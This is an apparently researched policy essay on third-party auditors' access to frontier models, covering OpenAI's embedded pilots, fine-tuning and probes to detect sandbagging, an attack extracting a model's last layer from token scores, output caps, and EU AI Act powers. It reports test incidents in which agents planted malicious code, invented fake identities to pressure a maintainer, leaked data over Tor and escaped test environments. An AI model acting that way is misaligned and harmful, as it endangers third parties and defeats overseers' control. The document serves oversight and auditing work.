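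METR can choose what to investigate within its one training run and can do its own elicitation experiments, although these are meant to draw out misbehaviour rather than measure dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will work on OpenAI's devices and can use some of their own tools and tests. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or decline, and Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

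Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn least about the models that only an embedded evaluator could have tested. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

Access to checkpoints can partly make up for not being able to fine-tune. If an early checkpoint solves problems that a later one fails, the model once had the ability, and later training either suppressed or damaged it. Fine-tuning the later checkpoint on a few examples would help show which. But comparing checkpoints reveals nothing about an ability that none of them displayed.

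### Is this what Altman promised?

Many AI safety researchers said that OpenAI's pilots fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She also objects that none of them can read the Slack messages OpenAI employees send one another. If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

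thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they don't meet the pledge, partly because none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The same post quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. According to the post, OpenAI had recently dismissed Balesni and two other researchers who criticised the terms. They may have a grievance, but they had also been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

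Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, compares the pilots with a standard METR proposed in October. Under that proposal, evaluators would ideally have access to code, including training code, and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is less expansive than METR had proposed.

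OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they have a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's announcement that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI links the pilots to its commitments under the White House accord.

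On the published terms, the critics are right that the access falls short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and a first phase that leads to broader access later would still not fulfill the pledge. METR can see more of Anthropic as a company and publish more freely about it, but the access Anthropic gives outsiders is not necessarily better in every respect. The OpenAI agreements are more specific about access to the models, and provide for sampling from checkpoints and, in Goodfire's case, work on internals.

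### Mythos 5.1 and the limits of voluntary testing

Developers can also withdraw access they have given before. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Ticong reports that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision had caused concern within the British government. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with companies including Anthropic.

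Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to selected American organisations because the model can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. That doesn't fully explain the refusal to let AISI test it, because Anthropic had restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, in the same way and still let AISI test that one. Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks some of this sensitive work. AISI could test Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but when Fable 5.1 blocked a request, the test would not show what Mythos 5.1 could do.

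The decision followed an earlier AISI test of models with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its testing partners had found incidents in which models exceeded a test's intended boundaries, and noted that such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards.

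These incidents may have made Anthropic more cautious about Mythos 5.1, but neither side has given that as the reason. The incidents show that the more of a model's restraints an auditor removes, the more secure the test environment has to be. The same would apply to a model an auditor had fine-tuned to stop refusing requests.

### Activations and fine-tuning

Of these arrangements, only Goodfire's pilot at OpenAI explicitly lets outsiders analyse a closed frontier model's internals. Goodfire's interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, will use their own platform at OpenAI during training runs. They will almost certainly read the model's activations, since interpretability tools work on these, but Mother Jones complains that Goodfire describes its "deep access" only vaguely.

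The pilot is not an audit in the usual sense. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's findings are mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements, and comments that this looks much like contract work. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The agreement still suggests that OpenAI is willing to let trusted outsiders read a model's internals on OpenAI's premises, which is the main permission an auditor would need to use probes. It does not show whether OpenAI would give the same permission to an assessor whose job was to publish unwelcome results.

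None of these accounts documents an outside evaluator fine-tuning a closed frontier model for an audit. Paying customers have fine-tuned some closed models, but not the newest ones. Token probabilities don't appear in the accounts either, although they are easier to provide than most of what evaluators received.

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem*, OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning of gpt-oss, rather than run the experiments themselves, because the work required infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. It hopes to use such reviews in other cases where outsiders can't practically run the tests.

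This is a fair reason not to ask a small non-profit to repeat a reinforcement learning project designed for an attacker with millions of dollars. It is a much weaker reason not to ask for the smaller experiments that recovered hidden abilities from locked models, since some of those experiments needed only a few demonstrations. Evaluators already working on OpenAI's devices could run these smaller experiments on OpenAI's infrastructure if OpenAI let them submit training jobs.

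## Why developers withhold fine-tuning and internals access

Developers' most serious reason for withholding fine-tuning and access to internals is the risk that an outsider could rebuild the model.

### What token scores reveal about the last layer

An outsider doesn't need to see a model's activations to learn how many there are. The last layer of a language model computes the token scores as

*s* = *Wh*

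where *h* holds *d* activations, and *W* has *d* columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The number *d*, called the hidden dimension, is a basic fact about the model's design. It is usually much smaller than the vocabulary (8,192 against 128,000, say), so the scores can't all vary independently.

In the miniature enzyme model, the scores for "Sorry", EcoRI and BamHI are 3, 2 and −1 on the GAATTC question and 3, 0 and 3 on the GGATCC question. On these and every other question, the "Sorry" score equals the BamHI score plus twice the EcoRI score, so only two of the three scores can vary freely. An outsider who noticed this would know that the last layer receives two activations.

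With a real model, the outsider collects the scores for many prompts and counts how many of these lists are independent of the others. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches *d*, then stops. The scores also reveal *W*, but not completely. For any invertible matrix *G* with *d* rows and columns,

*Wh* = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*)

so the scores fit *WG* as well as they fit *W*.

Carlini and colleagues carried out this attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from the unknown *G*, and found that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Charnock and colleagues base their warning about token probabilities on this attack.

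An auditor who could read activations, or gradients that reveal them, could recover *W* exactly, as in the miniature, along with every other matrix whose inputs and outputs they could read. With scores alone, the attack works only on the last layer, which has about 1 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total, in a 70-billion-parameter model with the dimensions above.

### How much a capped session could carry out

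A developer can answer this objection by limiting how much data leaves its machines. No method can determine more than *n* bits of unknown weights from *n* bits of output. To solve for one 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, for example, the auditor needs its outputs for about 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, those outputs take up 134 MB, as much as the matrix itself.

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. Over an unrestricted connection of 1 gigabit per second, someone could copy it in about four and a half hours. An output limit changes this completely:

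| Limit per session | Sessions needed to copy 2 TB | Time at one session a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 400,000 | 7,700 years |
| 100 MB | 20,000 | 385 years |
| 1 GB | 2,000 | 38 years |

A limit of 5 MB per session leaves enough room for the error curves and transcripts from an elicitation run. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would cut the number of sessions needed to steal them to a quarter, and several auditors could divide the work, but the theft would still take far too many sessions to be feasible. The limit has to cover all outgoing data, including logs and error messages.

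Short secrets could still leak (the hidden dimension, for example, fits in 14 bits), so the developer would also have to check the auditor's code.

A competitor could also train an imitation of the model on its replies, without recovering any weights. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information, lists both unauthorised copying of weights and indirect extraction through queries as possible research areas. The risk of imitation is a poor reason to refuse auditors in particular, because paying customers can collect far more text than a 5 MB limit would allow. Raw reasoning traces would be more useful to an imitator than ordinary replies, but developers already show such traces to some evaluators.

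### Trade secrets and evaluators who move between developers

Output limits can't stop people from remembering secrets and sharing them later. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One person familiar with the talks said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

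The talks also covered publication. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and Anthropic later agreed to let METR publish without the company's approval.

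Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would reserve the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

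The worry about rivals is reasonable. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally pass on what they know. They suggest borrowing controls from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's task requires, separation of duties, and logs of which files people opened and what they did.

Logs seem better than observers, who would see the evaluators' unpublished tests and learn which suspicions they were following up. Employees might also speak less freely with a colleague listening. Barring individuals from working at two developers at once would do little harm. Applying that rule to whole organisations would have been much more damaging, because METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn and few groups could have replaced it.

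Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose showing the most sensitive information only to some members of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. They suggest that an AI system could analyse information too sensitive even for that and give the auditors a summary. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential acquirers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

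Financial auditing shows what is possible, but AI evaluators don't yet have the institutions that make it work. Brundage and colleagues themselves call for an accreditation scheme and a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Until those exist, a developer that trusts an evaluator is relying on a contract and the evaluator's reputation.

A fact that is both a trade secret and evidence about risk is a harder problem. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, a competitor would like to know how many weights a model has, but that number also affects how many people could use a stolen copy. By the earlier estimates, a thief could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA on two H100s, while a trillion-parameter model would take 26.

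Or suppose a developer redesigned a model to do more of its reasoning in activations and less in text. The design could be commercially valuable, but it would also make the model's reasoning traces less reliable for catching sandbagging, and a reader who didn't know about the change would trust clean traces too much. Auditors can sometimes avoid this conflict by publishing what a design means for risk without describing the design. They could say that reasoning traces are weak evidence for this model, or that a stolen copy would run on a single server. A developer that objected even to those statements would be withholding information about risk, whatever its commercial reasons.

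### Models without safeguards

A model that an auditor has fine-tuned to stop refusing requests is dangerous if misused. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. They add that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers would learn how to get around its protections, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked.

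Developers have already accepted much of this risk by giving trusted testers access to helpful-only models and turning off classifiers for them. Probing activations adds little risk because it doesn't make a model less likely to refuse requests. Fine-tuning adds more because it can improve a model's dangerous skills as well as remove its refusals.

One commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post, accepts that fine-tuning interfaces could leak trade secrets and enable misuse. But the commenter expects developers to secure these interfaces anyway, because they will increasingly want protection from their own employees. The commenter thinks a developer could then admit outsiders without increasing the risk much, if they were far fewer than the employees with access, perhaps a fifth as many. That seems right if the outsiders work under the same controls as employees, but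 it applies less well to evaluators who run tests on their own computers.

The evaluators' own security became a concern in summer 2026. In July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions during a test by the UK institute, which showed weaknesses in the institute's controls. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), nobody had told the agents not to use their internet access against real people. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. Another left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

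The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. A human maintainer had already refused the malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

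OpenAI reported in August that the security company Irregular had told models they had no internet access when a configuration error had given them access. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

AISI planned tighter network controls, monitoring during tests, and checks that the agents could solve each task in the intended way. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. In August, OpenAI had promised to review its approach to third-party testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards and when a test must stop, but it did not set rules on these topics in that promise. Irregular said it was writing a paper on how to contain such tests.

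These incidents justify stricter controls on cyber tests, but they are a weak argument against white-box access. Both happened while evaluators were prompting models that could reach the internet. Probes, steering and most fine-tuning don't need an internet connection. OpenAI's own agents had also broken into Hugging Face that July, so keeping outsiders away does not guarantee that dangerous models are safe.

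### Staff time and release dates

Deeper access takes work from engineers, who have to build the interface, check the auditor's code and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues note that the few people with the right experience may not have time, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each audit and using standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate from scratch. They also report that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

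OpenAI says that by default it gives outside assessors models intended for release, and offers deeper access when a test requires it. This may keep costs down, but it means assessors must justify any request for deeper access, and they can't easily show in advance that fine-tuning will reveal something that prompting would miss.

The forum discussion of *Model access for third-parties* raises another drawback, which is that if one group gets special access, others will ask for it too. One participant considered this a good reason for METR not to disclose any special access it has. Another replied, more convincingly, that turning down such requests takes a developer almost no effort.

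Release dates are a more serious constraint, because longer assessments could delay a release. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who put assessments of more than 20 business days at the long end of the range. Most of the delay would come from approvals and debugging, much of which the two sides could do beforehand on an older model. Computing would add less time. On eight GPUs, the 40 LoRA runs in the example priced earlier would take about 14 hours, even inside an enclave.

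Auditors can run some tests after a release instead of just before it. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments and shorter reviews after a new release or a serious incident. A developer could apply this pattern to white-box tests, for example by letting an auditor fine-tune a released model and then repeat only the most informative runs on its successor. But an audit that starts after release can't prevent the release of a dangerous model.

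### Findings that could hurt the developer

A successful audit may produce results the developer does not want published. Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, according to Reuters, and a report that fine-tuning drew weapons knowledge out of a model could affect those plans. The developer might reasonably object that no customer can fine-tune the model that way. The auditor can answer this objection by reporting the scores before and after fine-tuning and stating who could do the training.

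Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the auditors' conclusions. Boards and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, while the public might get a redacted version. The opportunity to correct errors protects the developer from careless mistakes but, rightly, not from accurate findings that reflect badly on it.

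Fear of losing access can affect a report even when the developer can't veto it. METR and Redwood Research told readers of their Hugging Face investigation that they had worried about making developers less willing to invite outsiders in after serious incidents. According to Reuters, they said this had influenced their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report, although they stood by its findings. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

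Outside testing carries legal risks for both developers and auditors. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in the AISI test violated its terms of service, and a successful attack would have raised the question of who should compensate the victims. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours to protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. They say these should be narrow enough that victims can still hold someone liable.

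Developers may not always be free to decide whether to grant access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. That could help explain why AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI minister later said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

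### Which objections the technology would remove

Remote execution and enclaves address some of these objections much better than others. The table covers the case where the developer hosts the machines, which avoids most of the risk to the weights from physical attacks on enclaves.

| Objection | Remote execution | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor could copy the weights | Removed by a strict output limit | Removed by the same limit |
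| The auditor could learn the architecture | Reduced if the developer exposes only some layers and checks the code | Reduced in the same way |
| Evaluators could take secrets to a rival | Reduced, because they needn't see the training code | Reduced in the same way |
| The auditor could misuse a model without safeguards | Reduced, because the developer can watch requests and delete the adapter | Harder to detect, because the developer can't read the prompts |
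| A model under test could attack outsiders | Removed if the machines have no outside connection | Removed on the same condition |
| The work takes staff time and could delay a release | Remains | Worse, because both sides have more to set up and approve |
| The findings could be embarrassing or costly | Remains | Remains |
| A government could forbid the access | Remains | Remains |

For a developer that hosts the audit, an enclave adds almost nothing to the security of the weights. It mainly benefits the auditor, by keeping the test questions and training examples secret. Developers therefore don't need to wait for better enclaves before letting outsiders use probes or fine-tune a model. An auditor who is willing to reveal the tests, or write new ones afterwards, could start with remote execution.

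Probes would be the easiest method to allow first, because they leave the model's refusals in place and their results take up very little space. If a developer still refused to allow them, it would most likely be because of the staff time required, a wish to keep its architecture secret, or concern about the results it expected.

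## What laws and codes say about auditors' access

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties and demand access to a model for its own evaluation.

The Act leaves the details of a proper assessment to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted its safety and security chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to prove compliance another way.

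### What the Code asks for

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full from the Future of Life Institute, commits companies that sign it to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" in their evaluations and to minimising the risk that a model sandbags. Its examples of suitable techniques are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, better tools and more computing time per answer. Companies must also test whether their safeguards withstand attacks, and the chapter again includes fine-tuning among its examples.

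Under a separate passage, both outside evaluators and the company's own evaluation teams should get "adequate" access to the model, including some internals "as appropriate".

| Method or material | How the Code refers to it |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | An example of an elicitation technique and of an attack on safeguards, but not on the list of access for evaluators |
| Token scores | On the access list, "as appropriate" |
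| Activations and gradients | On the access list, "as appropriate" |
| Reasoning traces and a helpful-only model | On the access list, and also for outside evaluators after release |
| Weights | Not on the access list; after release, a public download is one way to give evaluators access |

The Code names all the main white-box methods, but it doesn't clearly entitle an outside evaluator to fine-tune a model. Outside evaluations must meet the same elicitation standard as internal ones, which is a reason to let the evaluator fine-tune. But a developer could argue that the Code mentions fine-tuning only as an example, or that the developer's own staff have already fine-tuned the model.

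The evaluator's best answer is another requirement in the same passage, that elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do. Prompting may be enough if the only plausible attacker is a customer who can send prompts, but if the attacker might steal the weights, the evaluation has to include what a thief could do with them. For security planning, the Code describes an outside attacker roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Such a group could easily afford the 40 LoRA runs priced earlier at $680. A developer whose security plans account for theft by this group would struggle to justify leaving fine-tuning out of its evaluations.

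Under the Code, developers may also weigh the security risks of deeper access, but they should respond with protective measures. For unreleased weights, those measures include limits on the rate of output and, as appropriate, attested secure enclaves. A developer with these measures in place has a weaker security argument for refusing a remote white-box audit.

Under the Code, evaluators should have enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after the Code came out, had far less time.

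The duty to use outside evaluators has two exceptions. One covers models that are no more capable or risky than an earlier model the company has judged acceptable. The other applies if the company searches early and still can't find anyone qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Few groups can run white-box tests, so a company that sets demanding qualifications could end up relying on this exception.

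### Weaker access but stronger rights after release

Under the Code, once a model is on the market, the company should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can provide this access through an interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. The Code's list of what evaluators should get doesn't include token scores, activations, gradients or fine-tuning.

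Evaluators get better terms than in private contracts such as OpenAI's. A company can't train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct. It normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings.

For evaluations before release, the Code prohibits companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. Fine-tuning on the developer's machines would probably require an exception, since the developer has to hold the training examples at least during the run.

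### How Charnock and colleagues interpret "appropriate"

Much depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through "best practice", "the state of the art", or more innovative methods. It defines best practice as what developers accept as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology.

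Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each standard. This is their interpretation, and the Code itself contains no such levels.

| Level | Model access | Time | Standard it corresponds to, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting, checkpoints, reasoning traces, a helpful-only version, and the option to turn safety classifiers off | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
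| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control over sampling, and classifier responses | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients and token scores, and fine-tuning with a custom error function | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Evaluators also get more information at each higher level. At AL1 they receive the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a list of dangerous topics in the training data. AL3 adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

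Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, and AL2 for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 might suit a major leap in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers and think existing safeguards could handle the remaining security risks.

They placed fine-tuning in AL2 partly because OpenAI and others had offered it before. OpenAI has since been closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. A developer couldn't convincingly argue from this that fine-tuning is no longer state of the art, because the Code's definition depends on the forefront of research and technology, which a company can't change by withdrawing a product. The definition of best practice is easier to weaken. If every developer refused a kind of access, none of them would accept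 it as best practice, and the standard would fall.

The case for leaving activations to AL3 has also weakened. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues argued for this because no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI has since agreed to let Goodfire analyse model internals, although mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The Code already lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators may need, and it doesn't reserve them for experimental audits.

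Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they had only public information about current access and that the Code is open to interpretation. They also warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, won't necessarily satisfy the Code. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code, could provide a more authoritative interpretation. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, chairs the group. The Commission says the group's purpose is to help make application of the Code coherent.

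### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, gives the Commission its own power to evaluate models. The AI Office can use it in two situations, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if earlier requests for information didn't provide enough to tell. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

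Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The table matches each kind of access the regulation lists with the methods it would probably allow.

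| Access the Commission may demand | Methods it would probably allow |
|---|---|
| A programming interface | Prompting, and token probabilities if the interface returns them |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state during an interaction | Probes and steering |
| Weights and the machines that host the model | Gradient search and fine-tuning |
| Any access the developer's employees have | Any method the developer's own staff can use |
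| Switching off logs of the Commission's activity | Testing without leaving the developer a record of the questions |

The regulation doesn't name fine-tuning, activations or gradients, but a developer whose employees routinely fine-tune its models would struggle to argue that the Commission can't ask to do the same. The developer must also ensure that technical limits don't materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can specify minimum speeds, which matters because a slow or overloaded interface could make 40 fine-tuning runs impractical.

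Access to weights might mean receiving a copy of them or using them on the developer's machines. The access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Remote execution can support almost every method an evaluator needs, so a developer would have a good argument that handing over a copy is disproportionate.

Switching off logs helps keep the tests secret, but the experts would have to trust the developer to do it. They could also ask for an enclave, since the Commission can specify the technical conditions of access.

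A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

Finding suitable experts may be harder than getting the legal authority. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify them, but developers can submit objections. The Commission can recruit through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members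 of the scientific panel directly.

### Has the Commission used these powers?

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers to grant access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but was not yet at the point of discussing access publicly.

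The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In separate requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

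In November, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that companies had answered the questions about how they use outside experts and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some of the incidents from the press.

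None of these accounts, the latest from 2 December, reports a demand for access under Article 92. Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and said investigations could follow. If the AI Office finds the replies insufficient, it will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation.

The AI Office would also need people who can carry one out. In 2025, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended that the office's AI safety unit grow to 100 staff, and said the Commission urgently needed to change how it recruits technical talent. Mätzler reports that the Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

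### The United States

American auditors still depend mainly on contracts for access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated agreements whose terms are rarely public.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues describe this requirement as narrow. It centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so the Hugging Face breach did not trigger it. The outside researchers who later investigated the breach could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Under a broader reporting duty, the authorities would have learned of the breach sooner, but that duty alone wouldn't have let anyone test the model.

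Goyal and colleagues also mention proposed federal legislation that would require audits of frontier AI companies. Auditors can't enforce it unless it becomes law. Even then, a developer might satisfy a general audit requirement by offering black-box access, unless the law specified more. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so auditors can't use it to compel access either.

Voluntary standards can still be useful in negotiations. Charnock and colleagues cite AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that calls for giving evaluators enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends letting evaluators fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune. This would cover open-weight models and models offered through commercial fine-tuning services, but not a closed model that only the developer can train.

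### What an auditor could enforce in December 2026

An expert appointed by the Commission would be in the strongest position, because a developer that refused access could face a fine. However, an independent auditor cannot invoke Article 92 alone, because only the Commission can decide to demand access.

An evaluator working under the Code can cite its wording on activations, gradients and elicitation, but would have to rely on the AI Office to act if the developer refused access. The office could treat insufficient access as evidence that the developer's risk assessment was inadequate. This would be easier to establish if the evaluator had documented the refusal and clearly explained what the missing test would have measured.

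For everyone else, the contract determines what they can enforce. Auditors should therefore try to get the Code's vaguer promises written into the contract as specific terms, such as which layers they can read, how many fine-tuning runs they can do, how long they have, and when they can publish.
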